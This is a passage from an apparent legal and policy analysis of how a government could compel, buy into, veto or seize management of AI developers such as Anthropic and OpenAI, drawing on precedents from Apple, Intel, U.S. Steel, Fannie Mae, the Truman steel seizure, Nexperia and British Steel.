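Rozenshtein finds the closest analogy to forced retraining in the FBI's attempts to make Apple help it open locked iPhones. In February 2016, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software for a phone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. The software would have switched off the features that limit passcode guesses, so the FBI could try every combination. Apple estimated the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and warned that such a tool would endanger its other customers. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled.

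In Brooklyn, another magistrate judge refused to make Apple unlock a drug suspect's phone. He concluded that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The demand was milder than the one in California because the phone ran older software that Apple already knew how to bypass.

Both cases arose under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work. The Act fills gaps in other laws and does not mention making companies build anything. The DPA expressly grants power to compel, so the government would have a stronger legal case against Anthropic than it had against Apple. The Brooklyn decision, as a magistrate judge's ruling, also binds no other court. It is useful mainly as a sign that judges may resist when officials stretch an old statute to force a technology company to work for the government.

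The demands also differ in size. Apple would have had to write one tool for one phone, whereas a military that depended on a retrained Claude would want repairs and new versions for years, each requiring more work from an unwilling supplier.

### When officials operate a private factory

In pollution cases, American courts have had to decide when wartime direction made the US government the operator of a factory it did not own. Under the Superfund law of 1980, those who operated a site when hazardous waste was dumped there can be required to help pay for the cleanup, so companies that own old war plants have tried to prove that the government once ran them.

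The Supreme Court set the test for an operator in United States v. Bestfoods (1998), which concerned a Michigan chemical plant and the parent of the company that owned it. An operator must "manage, direct, or conduct operations specifically related to pollution", such as waste disposal or decisions about following environmental rules. Owning the subsidiary and sharing directors with it did not make the parent an operator. The Court treated who ran the plant as a separate question from who controlled the company. On that reasoning, officials could run a developer's training project without controlling the developer, and vice versa.

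Two decisions by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, show when a government counts as the operator of a plant. In FMC v. Department of Commerce (1994), the court held that the government had operated a rayon plant in Virginia during the Second World War. Japan had cut off most of America's natural rubber, and the government needed strong rayon for tyres made with synthetic rubber. In PPG Industries v. United States (2020), the court held that the government had not operated a New Jersey plant that made chromium chemicals, which the government also wanted for the war.

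| Fact | Rayon plant: operator | Chromium plant: not an operator | Equivalent for a military AI model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product | The government had the plant switch to a new kind of rayon | The plant went on making its usual chemicals | Does the order require a model the developer would not otherwise train? |
| Equipment and supplies | The government supplied machinery and had plants built to provide raw materials | The company ran its own equipment | Who provides the chips and the training data? |
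| Workers | Officials took part in managing and supervising them | The company managed its own staff | Can officials direct or remove engineers? |
| Output and sales | Officials decided the quantity, price and buyers | Wartime rules for the industry influenced all three | Who decides how many copies run, and for whom? |
| Waste | It was an inherent part of the process the government demanded | The company decided how to handle it | Who decides on safeguards and on failed safety tests? |

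Four years before Bestfoods, the court decided the rayon case by asking whether the government had substantial control over the plant. Some of the facts it relied on, such as the price of rayon, have little to do with pollution, so a court today might find the case closer than it looked in 1994.

In United States v. Vertac Chemical Corp. (1995), another federal appeals court considered orders under the DPA itself. The government had used the act to order Agent Orange from Hercules, which made the herbicide at a plant in Arkansas. The court held that the government was not an operator of the plant. On this view, compelling a company to make a product does not make the government an operator if the company still runs the factory.

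### An order to train a military model

Suppose the Pentagon orders a developer to train a model for planning military operations, deliver it within six months, and reserve 30% of its chips for the job during the first four months. The developer chooses the data, training method, tests and staff. The order is compulsory and takes one core decision, what to train, away from the developer. But the developer still runs the project, as Hercules ran its plant, so by analogy with these cases the government is a demanding customer that can legally compel the work.

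The order would still affect the developer's other plans. If the developer had planned to use all its chips for four months to train its next commercial model, that model would be only 70% trained by then. The remaining 30% would take another 1.2 months at full capacity, so the order would delay the model by about five weeks, even though officials had given no instruction about its schedule.

Now suppose that officials supply classified data and a government data centre, station their own staff on the project, approve the training examples, and decide when the model is ready. The project then resembles the rayon plant, even though the developer's engineers still type the commands. A real order would probably fall between these two versions. The government's say over who works on the project should count for little on its own, because the government has that say on any classified project by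 granting and withdrawing security clearances.

The Superfund law does not cover AI models, so a court would not apply Bestfoods to such an order directly, but its focus on the operations that cause the harm is still the most useful idea to borrow. For an AI model, those operations are choosing what behaviour to reward, designing safeguards, and deciding what to do when a safety test fails. An official who can order the developer to deliver a model that has failed its tests is running the most important part of the project, even without ever being on site. Observing the work every day would not, by itself, amount to running it.

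In either version, the developer's own leaders decide about its other models, its customers and most of its spending. How much control this gives them in practice depends heavily on the size of the order. If the Pentagon reserved 90% of the chips instead of 30%, the managers would keep their jobs and their legal rights but have little computing power left to train their own models.

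## Shares, vetoes and board seats held by the government

A government's control over a company's decisions does not always depend on how much of the company it owns. In 2025 the United States acquired about a tenth of the chip maker Intel and agreed to vote its shares nearly always as Intel's directors recommend. That summer it also received a single share in U.S. Steel. The share carries no claim on profits but lets the president stop the company from closing a factory.

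### Intel: a tenth of the shares and almost no say

The government had promised Intel money under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to pay $8.9 billion of it in return for shares. Intel (2025) announced that the government would get 433.3 million shares, a stake of 9.9%, with no board seat and no special rights to information.

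According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), which describes the deal, the department also agreed to vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against any others. It may vote freely only when the vote concerns a breach of the agreement, could seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government, or could stop Intel from meeting its obligations under the deal. The exception for damage to the relationship is vague enough for officials to stretch, but it applies only to shareholder votes, and most core decisions are made without one.

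The government's 9.9% stake in Intel strengthens the company's managers against its other shareholders. If every share votes and the government votes with the board, opponents need about 55.5% of the remaining shares to win a majority.

The deal does pressure Intel on one core decision, whether to sell its foundry business, which makes chips. If Intel's stake in that business falls below 51% within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. At a share price of $100, the government would pay $4.8 billion for shares worth $24 billion, largely at the other shareholders' expense. Intel can still sell the business, but it has a strong reason to wait until the government's option expires.

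Two weeks before the government agreed to take a stake in Intel, President Trump publicly demanded that the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Trump softened after the two met, and Tan kept his job. Because the government did not yet own the shares, any pressure it put on Intel came from its other powers, such as its control over subsidies and export licences. Intel warned investors that these powers, together with the government's shares, might limit the deals it could make in future.

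### U.S. Steel: no equity and a list of vetoes

The Japanese company Nippon Steel bought all of U.S. Steel in June 2025 for nearly $15 billion. President Biden had blocked the purchase on national security grounds. President Trump let it proceed after the two companies signed an agreement with the U.S. government that gave it a golden share.

U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, shift production or jobs abroad, or close factories, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's description of the terms (Fortune, 2025). Other decisions that need consent include cutting base salaries through 2030, reducing or delaying $10.8 billion of planned investment, and buying American competitors (Newsio, 2025). The government may also appoint one independent director (S&P Global).

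The company's charter gives the power of consent to Trump by name for as long as he is president. At any other time, the Treasury and Commerce departments hold it, according to Spotlight PA (2025). In November 2025, Trump delegated the power to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, in a letter to the company. Naming one person makes the share unusual even among golden shares, because Trump can decide alone, while a later president would have to act through the departments.

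The administration used the share within three months. U.S. Steel had planned to shut down its plant in Granite City, Illinois, and Trump used his authority to block the closure, according to *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025). The veto in effect required the company to keep operating a plant that its managers wanted to shut. This makes a veto over ending an activity closer to a command than a veto over starting one.

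Nippon Steel still decides everything not on the list, such as which steel to make, what to charge and whom to appoint as chief executive. In Grossman and Hart's terms, it has kept the residual control rights. The foreign-investment rule, however, would probably count a foreigner with the same vetoes as controlling the company.

A similar share in an AI company would be most useful for preventing changes. It could stop a developer from retiring a model the military relied on, or from moving its research abroad. It would not have helped the Pentagon remove Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, because those limits were already in the contract. A veto holder can get a change only by blocking something else the company wants and bargaining over it.

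### One percent of a Chinese social network

Chinese officials use a similar arrangement, known as a special management share. A state-backed investor buys a small stake, typically 1%, in the part of an internet company that runs its Chinese platform, and receives a board seat.

Weibo, a Chinese social network listed in New York, says in its annual reports to American regulators that an affiliate of the state-backed China Internet Investment Fund bought 1% of Beijing Weimeng Technology in April 2020. Weimeng holds Weibo's operating licences in China. The affiliate paid about 10.7 million yuan, roughly $1.5 million. It may appoint one of Weimeng's three directors and veto certain decisions about content and certain future fundraising.

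The other two directors can outvote the state's appointee on most questions, so the seat alone mainly gives the state information. The veto is more intrusive, because a social network chooses what to show users every day, whereas a steel company rarely moves its headquarters. The veto's reach depends on which decisions count as "certain" ones. In 2021, ByteDance, which develops TikTok and some of China's most widely used AI models, accepted a similar 1% state stake and board seat at its main Chinese subsidiary.

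Chinese regulators could already order Weibo to remove posts, so the share probably added less to their power than it would have in a country with weaker censorship laws. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing likewise has little need to take over AI developers, because it can influence them through party channels, model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power. The article calls this "state steering" and adds that a nationalized developer could lose its best researchers and fall behind. A board seat can give officials early knowledge of a company's plans without driving researchers away.

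### Proposals for public stakes in AI companies

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced his plan for a 50% tax on AI companies' stock, paid in shares. Fortune (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI as the targets. The bill covers AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The fund that received the shares could never sell them.

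A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. In an earlier article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also asked for equal representation on each company's board.

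OpenAI first approached the White House about its own proposal more than a year before the June discussions, and in July the Financial Times reported that its executives had suggested giving the government 5% of the company. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) valued the stake at $42.6 billion and noted that the plan might need an act of Congress. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the shares could pay for a fund that distributes money to American households. The same article quotes Trump as saying that his ideas and Sanders's were not far apart "as far as economics is concerned". The large difference is over votes, which are central to Sanders's plan but hardly featured in the reported talks with OpenAI.

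| Proposal | Stake | Voting rights | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders's bill | 50% of each large AI company | A public commission votes the shares | Not enacted, and unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, in Roll Call's view |
| OpenAI's offer | 5% of OpenAI, perhaps with similar stakes in other developers | None reported | Early talks in July, with no announced deal |
| Trump's remarks | Unspecified | Unspecified | "I might", in an interview published on 1 October |

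In that interview, Trump ruled out nationalizing AI companies but left open the possibility of taking shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic and the administration had denied discussing such a stake. None of these proposals has yet given the government shares in a frontier developer.

Even Sanders's plan might give the public less control than a 50% stake suggests. In a company with one class of shares, half the votes can block any motion that needs a majority, but cannot pass one alone. At Anthropic, the ordinary voting shares together carry 49.9% of the votes on most matters, so half of them would carry about 25%. A commission that owned half of OpenAI's ordinary shares would choose none of the directors, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints them all. To give the public a say that matches its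 share of the profits, the bill would have to override these companies' charters or secure the equal board seats Sanders first asked for.

A stake without votes gives the government no operational control, but it could weaken the government's oversight. If Washington owned 5% of OpenAI, a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the government about $4.3 billion. That is a small sum for the federal budget, but presidents may still care about it. In the same interview, Trump said that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion, and a president who cites such gains in public has a reason to avoid rules that would reduce them.

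### What two attorneys general required of OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2025 it needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where the charity is incorporated, and California, where it is based, to let it reorganize its business. A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors for misusing its assets, so American states give this job to their attorneys general. They can ask a court to stop a charity from giving up its assets for less than they are worth or abandoning its purpose.

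In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement that she did not object, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Besides requiring directors to ignore shareholders' profits on safety questions and confirming the OpenAI Foundation's power over the board of the business, the terms changed who could overrule whom:

- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
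- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the board of the business, whose meetings the chair may attend as an observer.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors had to be people who did not also sit on the board of the business.
- OpenAI must give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance, and it promised California that it would stay in the state.

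These terms regulate governance more deeply than SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which lets a developer choose its own safety process. The attorneys general secured a committee that can stop a release against the executives' wishes, but they did not get that power themselves. If the committee approves a model that Jennings considers dangerous, she cannot withdraw it under these terms and would have to show a court that OpenAI had broken a commitment or neglected its charitable purpose.

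The committee's independence is also limited. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, so the people who could remove the business's directors were mostly those same directors. The requirement for two directors who do not sit on both boards, one of whom can be the committee's chair, only partly fixes this.

Jennings and Bonta got these terms much as the Commerce Department got concessions from Anthropic in June 2026. In both cases, officials could hold up something the company badly wanted, and the company negotiated. However, Jennings and Bonta's conditions were more closely related to the reason they had this power, because officials who protect a charity's mission have good grounds to ask who will defend it after investors gain a larger share of the business. The state also published the main terms, so outsiders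 can check at least some of them.

### Taking only Anthropic's controlling shares

The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the shares but has full power over appointments. At Anthropic, the shares with the most power have no economic rights at all. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that this makes the company unusually cheap to seize.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds details about when some of the special rights end.

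| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Founders, the public and other investors | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including for directors the trust does not choose | None |
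| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |

Porcaro compares Anthropic with a simpler company that has 100 million identical shares worth $2 each. A government that took all of that company's shares would owe about $200 million, but it could get control for about $102 million by taking 51% of them, because a majority shareholder can replace the directors, who can replace the executives. At Anthropic, the government would need only two shares, Class F and Class T, which together carry the power to elect the whole board and decide almost every shareholder vote.

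The owners of those two shares would be entitled to compensation. Porcaro expects it to be more than zero, because control has value, but perhaps far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation at which Anthropic hoped to sell its shares. Ordinary shareholders might have a weak claim, because they would still own all of the company's economic value, they never controlled the company, and its directors could already put its public purpose ahead of shareholders' profits.

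The filing supports his description of the structure. Anthropic closed the offering on 20 November, ten days after his article appeared, and was due to issue the founders' share immediately before the closing (Anthropic, 2026). Both shares he wrote about should therefore exist now. On paper, anyone who held both could choose every director.

Some details complicate his plan. The Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. If the government seized the share and the charter still applied as written, five of the seven founders might be able to cancel it by leaving that company. The Class T share has no expiry date and elects the majority of the board, so it is probably more valuable to a government. But Mowshowitz reads the structure as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust, in which case they might also be able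 to overrule a government that held only the Class T share. A law that authorized the seizure could try to close these gaps by changing the charter.

Porcaro concedes that a seizure could face legal objections. Shareholders could dispute the price or argue that the government had in effect taken their property too, especially if the seizure destroyed the value of their shares. If the president acted alone, they could argue that Congress had to authorize it. A court might also distrust the idea of taking two shares to gain control of a company, because it is fairly new. Porcaro also notes that engineers could leave, and he thinks a seizure may be unlikely any time soon.

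The objection about the other shareholders' property looks the most serious. If Anthropic's shares fell to half the offering price, investors would lose roughly $700 billion, and a court would struggle to treat that as an unrelated side effect. A discount is therefore far from certain, but Porcaro's point about control does not depend on it. If the government bought every share that Amazon and Google own, those shares would generally gain votes, but the founders' single share would still outvote them, whereas two shares that pay nothing would let the government replace the board.

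### A passive stake, a veto share and a board majority

The five questions about government powers give clearly different answers for these three kinds of holding.

| | Passive stake, as at Intel | Veto share, as at U.S. Steel | Right to appoint most directors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit or command? | Neither | Limit, but a command to continue when it forbids stopping | Command, through the directors |
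| Matters covered | Hardly any | Decisions on a list | Everything the board can decide |
| Rule for all? | No, one company | No, one company | No, one company |
| Refusal and review | Managers can ignore the government's wishes | The company can sue if officials go beyond the list | Directors who refuse can lose their seats |
| Managers | No say | Little or no say | Chooses the people who hire and dismiss them |

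The right to appoint a majority of directors gives a government operational control. Suppose officials want a developer to drop its ban on using a model for autonomous weapons. They can only ask if the government holds a passive stake. A veto share lets them threaten to block a factory closure or a merger until the company gives in, but its managers still make the decision. With a board majority, officials can appoint directors who share their view, and those directors can instruct the chief executive to drop the ban and replace any who refuses. The government could use the same power over later decisions about training or spending, including ones nobody has anticipated.

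A government that appoints directors can influence a company's decisions, but its control has legal limits. Under Delaware law, directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders, whoever appointed them, and shareholders can sue a director who simply follows an official's orders at the company's expense. Anthropic's trustees have the right to choose most of its directors and do not expect to run the company. Even so, a government can pick people who already agree with it, and courts usually defer to directors who can give an honest business reason for a decision. Directors of a public benefit corporation can draw on a wider range of reasons. A government that never used its power of appointment would leave the managers in charge from day to day but could still override them whenever it liked.

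A veto share is harder to classify because its effect depends on which decisions require the government's consent. The share in U.S. Steel covers some core decisions but leaves most of the business to Nippon Steel, so it falls short of operational control of the company. A share in an AI company that required consent for every release, every change to a safeguard, the annual budget and the dismissal of executives would leave managers very little to decide alone. They could still refuse to do what officials wanted, but the company would then have to keep its old models and last year's budget. It could not do so for long in an industry that replaces its best models within months.

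## Seizure of management: receivership, conservatorship and nationalization

A government that takes over a company's management can give orders itself instead of bargaining with the managers, as it must when it holds only vetoes. American officials have taken over mortgage companies, banks and coal mines. The legal forms differ in who receives the managers' powers, who authorizes the takeover, how long it lasts and what the owners keep.

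| Form | Who gets the managers' powers | Authority | Duration | What the owners keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservatorship | An agency or outsider who must preserve the company | Usually a statute | Until the company is sound, often with no deadline | Their shares, but little or no say |
| Receivership | An outsider who manages the assets or winds them up | A court, or an agency under a statute | Until a sale or the end of the dispute | Whatever is left after the creditors |
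| Temporary possession | Officials, often working through the existing managers | A statute, usually for wartime | Until the emergency ends | Title to the business, and often a claim for compensation |
| Nationalization | The state, as owner | A statute | Indefinite | Compensation, if any |

One takeover can pass through several of these forms. British ministers directed British Steel's operations for 15 months before they nationalized it.

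### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are shareholder-owned companies that buy mortgages from American lenders. In July 2008, when both were near collapse, Congress created the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) and gave it power to take them over. The agency did so on 6 September.

Under the U.S. Code's *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities*, an agency acting as conservator immediately succeeds to all the rights and powers of the company and of "any stockholder, officer, or director". It may then run the business, and it gains what Grossman and Hart call residual control rights without buying any shares.

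The statute lists twelve grounds for a takeover. Most are financial, such as debts that exceed assets, but others include hiding records from examiners and wilfully violating a final cease-and-desist order. Another is the company's consent, which both boards gave in 2008. The law makes consent easier by protecting directors who agree in good faith from shareholder lawsuits. A company that objects has 30 days to ask a federal court to remove the agency.

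A conservator may do what is needed to make the company solvent and carry on its business. A receiver under the same law must liquidate the company, and the appointment ends the shareholders' rights except any right to payment.

FHFA replaced the chief executives of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It then appointed new boards and, according to Freddie Mac, delegated certain responsibilities to them. The directors have since supervised the executives much as other directors do, but their powers belong to FHFA, which can revoke them.

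The shareholders kept their shares but lost nearly everything that made them valuable. In return for its support, the Treasury received preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9% of the common stock. In 2012, the Treasury and FHFA changed the terms so that almost all profits went to the Treasury. In Perry Capital v. Mnuchin, the D.C. Circuit (2017) held that the 2008 law barred the shareholders' statutory claims and rejected most of their other claims. The Supreme Court held in Collins v. Yellen (2021) that the 2012 change was within FHFA's powers, partly because the law lets the agency consider its own interests and not only the company's. In 2023, a jury awarded shareholders about $612 million on a surviving contract claim.

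Both companies were still in conservatorship in September 2025, 17 years after it began. The law sets no time limit.

### Truman and the steel mills

In April 1952, with the United States fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. No law authorized the seizure. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the United States.

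In Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 that Truman had no power to seize the steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's authority had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that being commander in chief did not entitle Truman to seize private property at home to keep factories running. Two statutes did let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle strikes.

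Judges today rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. He reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. He put Truman's seizure in the weakest category.

A president who sent officials to run Anthropic without statutory authority could argue that Congress has never voted against nationalizing AI companies. Anthropic's lawyers would reply that Congress let the requisition power in the Defense Production Act lapse, and Anthropic would probably win. But Youngstown does not stop Congress from authorizing a takeover by law, and it offers limited protection against a short seizure. The courts decided that case exceptionally fast, and the government still held the steel mills for almost eight weeks, which is long enough to copy a model's weights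 or train a new version.

### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Two cases about mines in the Second World War show that whether the government owes compensation can depend heavily on whether officials take possession.

In 1943, the US government seized Pewee Coal's mine, along with most other coal mines in the country, to prevent a national strike. Its managers ran it as government agents, under the American flag and signs reading "United States Property!" The company sued over losses during the five and a half months of government possession and won $2,241.46. In United States v. Pewee Coal Co. (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the award 5-4. Justice Black reasoned that a government that takes over a business must bear its losses, as any other operator would.

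United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co. (1958) concerned a 1942 order that closed gold mines because officials hoped the miners would dig copper instead. The owners could do almost nothing with their mines until 1945, so they arguably suffered more than Pewee, but the Court awarded them no compensation. It reasoned that the government had not occupied or used the mines, and that wartime rules often cause heavy losses without requiring payment. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented because he thought the order had the same practical effect as taking temporary possession.

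Suppose an AI model earns $20 million a day and officials interrupt its sale for 18 days, costing the company $360 million. If officials ordered the company to switch the model off, they could cite Central Eureka to argue that the government owes nothing. If they took over the servers to run the model themselves, the company could cite Pewee to claim compensation. Officials who worry about cost therefore have a reason to choose an order over a takeover. Under later cases, owners can claim compensation for a severe enough order even if the government never takes possession, but such claims rarely succeed.

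Physical possession is an awkward test for software because officials could copy a model's weights and leave the original running, with nothing missing from the company's servers. The company's best precedent for a compensation claim might be Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984). There, the Supreme Court recognized trade secrets as property and held that the government could owe a pesticide maker compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep secret. A claim over copied weights would probably depend on whether officials shared them or used them to compete with the company.

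### Nexperia: a minister's veto and a court's appointees

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes basic chips, many of them for cars. Its chief executive then, Zhang Xuezheng, had founded its Chinese owner, Wingtech. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to gain the power to block or reverse company decisions, such as moving technology or production abroad. He could not decide what Nexperia made or appoint anyone to run it.

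The following day, members of Nexperia's board petitioned the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears company disputes. According to CMS, they alleged that Zhang had harmed Nexperia by favouring affiliated Chinese companies. The same day, the court suspended him, appointed an independent director, and transferred Wingtech's shares to an administrator.

The minister had a veto, and the court put new people in charge. The Dutch government's statement in October that it had effectively seized control of the company, reported by AP, overstates what the minister did. He lifted his order in November 2025, after China had restricted exports of Nexperia's chips and carmakers had begun to run short, but the court's measures stayed in force. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended.

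In early November, Nexperia, under the court's appointees, sued its parent company Wingtech, its Chinese subsidiary and Zhang for damages that it puts at $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). On 11 November the court let the appointees look for investors willing to buy a majority or minority stake. It also barred Wingtech from obstructing the search or approaching those investors without written consent. Most violations carry fines of €5 million each or per day, up to €300 million in total, according to Wingtech's filing, as reported in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

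Wingtech says the appointees want to leave it with only the Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest, which it calls expropriation. The appointees deny this and say nobody has decided to reduce Wingtech's ownership. Wingtech said it would appeal, and maintains the ruling has no effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)).

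Wingtech still owns Nexperia but cannot vote its shares, so it has lost operational control of the parts the court can reach. The court's appointees do not control the whole company. They say that Wingtech and local managers now run the Chinese subsidiaries, and Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace the lost supply. A court that took over an AI company could have a similar problem with data centres abroad, or with a foreign office that held a copy of the weights.

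### British Steel: control before ownership

British Steel's plant at Scunthorpe has the last two blast furnaces in Britain that make steel from raw materials. In spring 2025 its Chinese owner, Jingye, was considering closing them. A blast furnace that goes cold may never run again, so Parliament met on a Saturday in April and passed an emergency law in one day.

The UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* lets a minister give binding directions to a steel company in England and its directors if the company might stop using certain assets and the minister thinks their use is in the public interest. The directions may require the company to sign contracts, appoint officers, make payments or exercise "a function of management in a particular way". Disobeying them without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

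If the company disobeys, or the minister thinks it might, the minister can do anything the company could do to keep those assets in safe use. That includes entering the site by force, hiring staff and making any management decision. The law treats these acts as the company's own, and the government can charge the company or its group for the cost. The minister does not need a court's permission for any of this, and the Act lets ministers decide whether to pay compensation.

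Jingye kept all its shares throughout, but Kirka (2026), in *‘British Steel now belongs to the British people’*, describes the government as having taken "operational control" in 2025, which is accurate for the steelworks. The minister could use his powers only to keep the specified assets running safely. Jingye still decided whether to sell the company, and it refused the government's terms.

By May 2026 the government had spent about £484 million, or roughly £37 million a month, on wages, raw materials and other running costs. McDonald (2026), a junior business minister, told Parliament that officials were still on site and that talks about buying the company had failed. Parliament passed a nationalization law on 15 July. The government took ownership outside working hours, before showing Parliament the regulations that carried out the transfer, and announced the move on 16 July.

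Compensation is still in dispute. In Hansard's *British Steel* (2026), a minister promises to appoint an independent valuer in the autumn and adds that compensation "could be nil" because the company had been losing money for some time. Jingye, which says it has invested more than £1.2 billion, threatened legal action against officials and British Steel's managers (Jingye Steel, 2026). The 2025 Act protects managers from being sued for following a minister's directions, at least in English courts. In late August, Jingye was still demanding full compensation under international law, according to *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* (Arnoldi, 2026).

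A law of this kind for AI would help a government keep a model running when its developer planned to retire it. It would be much less useful to a government worried about a dangerous model, because its powers exist to keep something operating, and an order to stop does not usually require taking over the developer's management.

### Routes to taking over an American AI company

No American law gives an agency the powers over AI companies that FHFA has over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The closest is probably section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, one of the two statutes whose conditions Truman's lawyers admitted they had not met. It lets the president take possession of a plant or other facility if its owner refuses certain orders for goods that only the armed forces will use. The section covers "articles or materials", and nobody has tested whether an AI model counts as either.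 It would also let officials run only a facility, such as a data centre, and not the whole company.

Congress could pass a new statute using the 2008 law as a template, but the grounds for a takeover would be hard to define. An agency can measure whether a mortgage company's debts exceed its assets, and bank examiners have decades of practice judging whether a bank is "unsafe or unsound". Nobody has comparable experience judging whether an AI company is too dangerous to be left to its managers. If the grounds were vague, officials could threaten a conservatorship whenever they disliked a release, and the company might give in long before the 30-day window for a court challenge opened.

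Some bills mention nationalization. The Cairo Review quotes "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" from a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, and interprets this as contingency planning for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The same phrase appears in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Their bill would have the Energy Department test advanced systems and develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization. Even if the bill passed, this request for options would not authorize anyone to take over a company.

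Eminent domain also requires authority and an appropriation from Congress. The government normally uses it for land, but courts have accepted that it can cover less tangible property. When the Raiders football team planned to move to Los Angeles, the city of Oakland tried to take the whole franchise. California's Supreme Court held in City of Oakland v. Oakland Raiders (1982) that the law did not rule this out, though a lower court later stopped the city because the seizure would burden interstate commerce. That objection would not stop Congress, but the price might. The $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic hopes for is about a fifth of annual federal spending. Taking only the controlling shares might cost much less, if courts allowed it.

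A court receivership does not require a new law. The FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission sometimes ask judges to put a company accused of fraud under a receiver, usually to stop its owners from hiding or spending the money. Judges regard this as an extreme remedy and would be reluctant to use it on a solvent company with working management. There are precedents, however:

- Delaware's Court of Chancery ordered the sale of TransPerfect, a profitable translation company, in 2015 because its two owners could not agree on how to run it. Anthropic and OpenAI's business are also Delaware corporations. But someone inside the company would have to bring such a case, and the directors would have to be deadlocked.
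- In 2006 a federal judge gave control of medical care in California's prisons to a receiver, after state officials had failed to carry out earlier orders. A judge might do the same to an AI company that repeatedly ignored an injunction about its safety tests.

In both kinds of case, the receiver answers to the judge. An agency that asked for a receivership could suggest a receiver and argue for conditions, but it could not then order the receiver to release a model. Most court receiverships would therefore fall outside Manifold's definition of a federal takeover.

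A developer in financial trouble might also agree to a takeover. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG $85 billion to save it from bankruptcy, in return for 79.9% of the company and a new chief executive. A former shareholder sued. In 2015 a judge found that the Fed had no legal authority to demand the stake, but awarded no damages because the shares would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court dismissed the claim in 2017. Officials who rescue a failing company can therefore gain control of it quickly and with little legal risk. Anthropic's huge commitments to buy computing power make a takeover like this a real possibility, though its share sale has given it far more cash.

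Of these routes, only a new statute could reliably put officials in charge of a healthy developer. President Trump has ruled out nationalizing AI companies, so the question is more likely to come up again after a market crash or an AI disaster.

### The case for public ownership

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), by security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders, proposes a takeover in the first of those situations. Schneier and Sanders expect the two companies to struggle to make money, since models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are only a few months behind. They want Congress to turn the research side into something like a national laboratory if investors give up, with local or regional utilities running the data centres.

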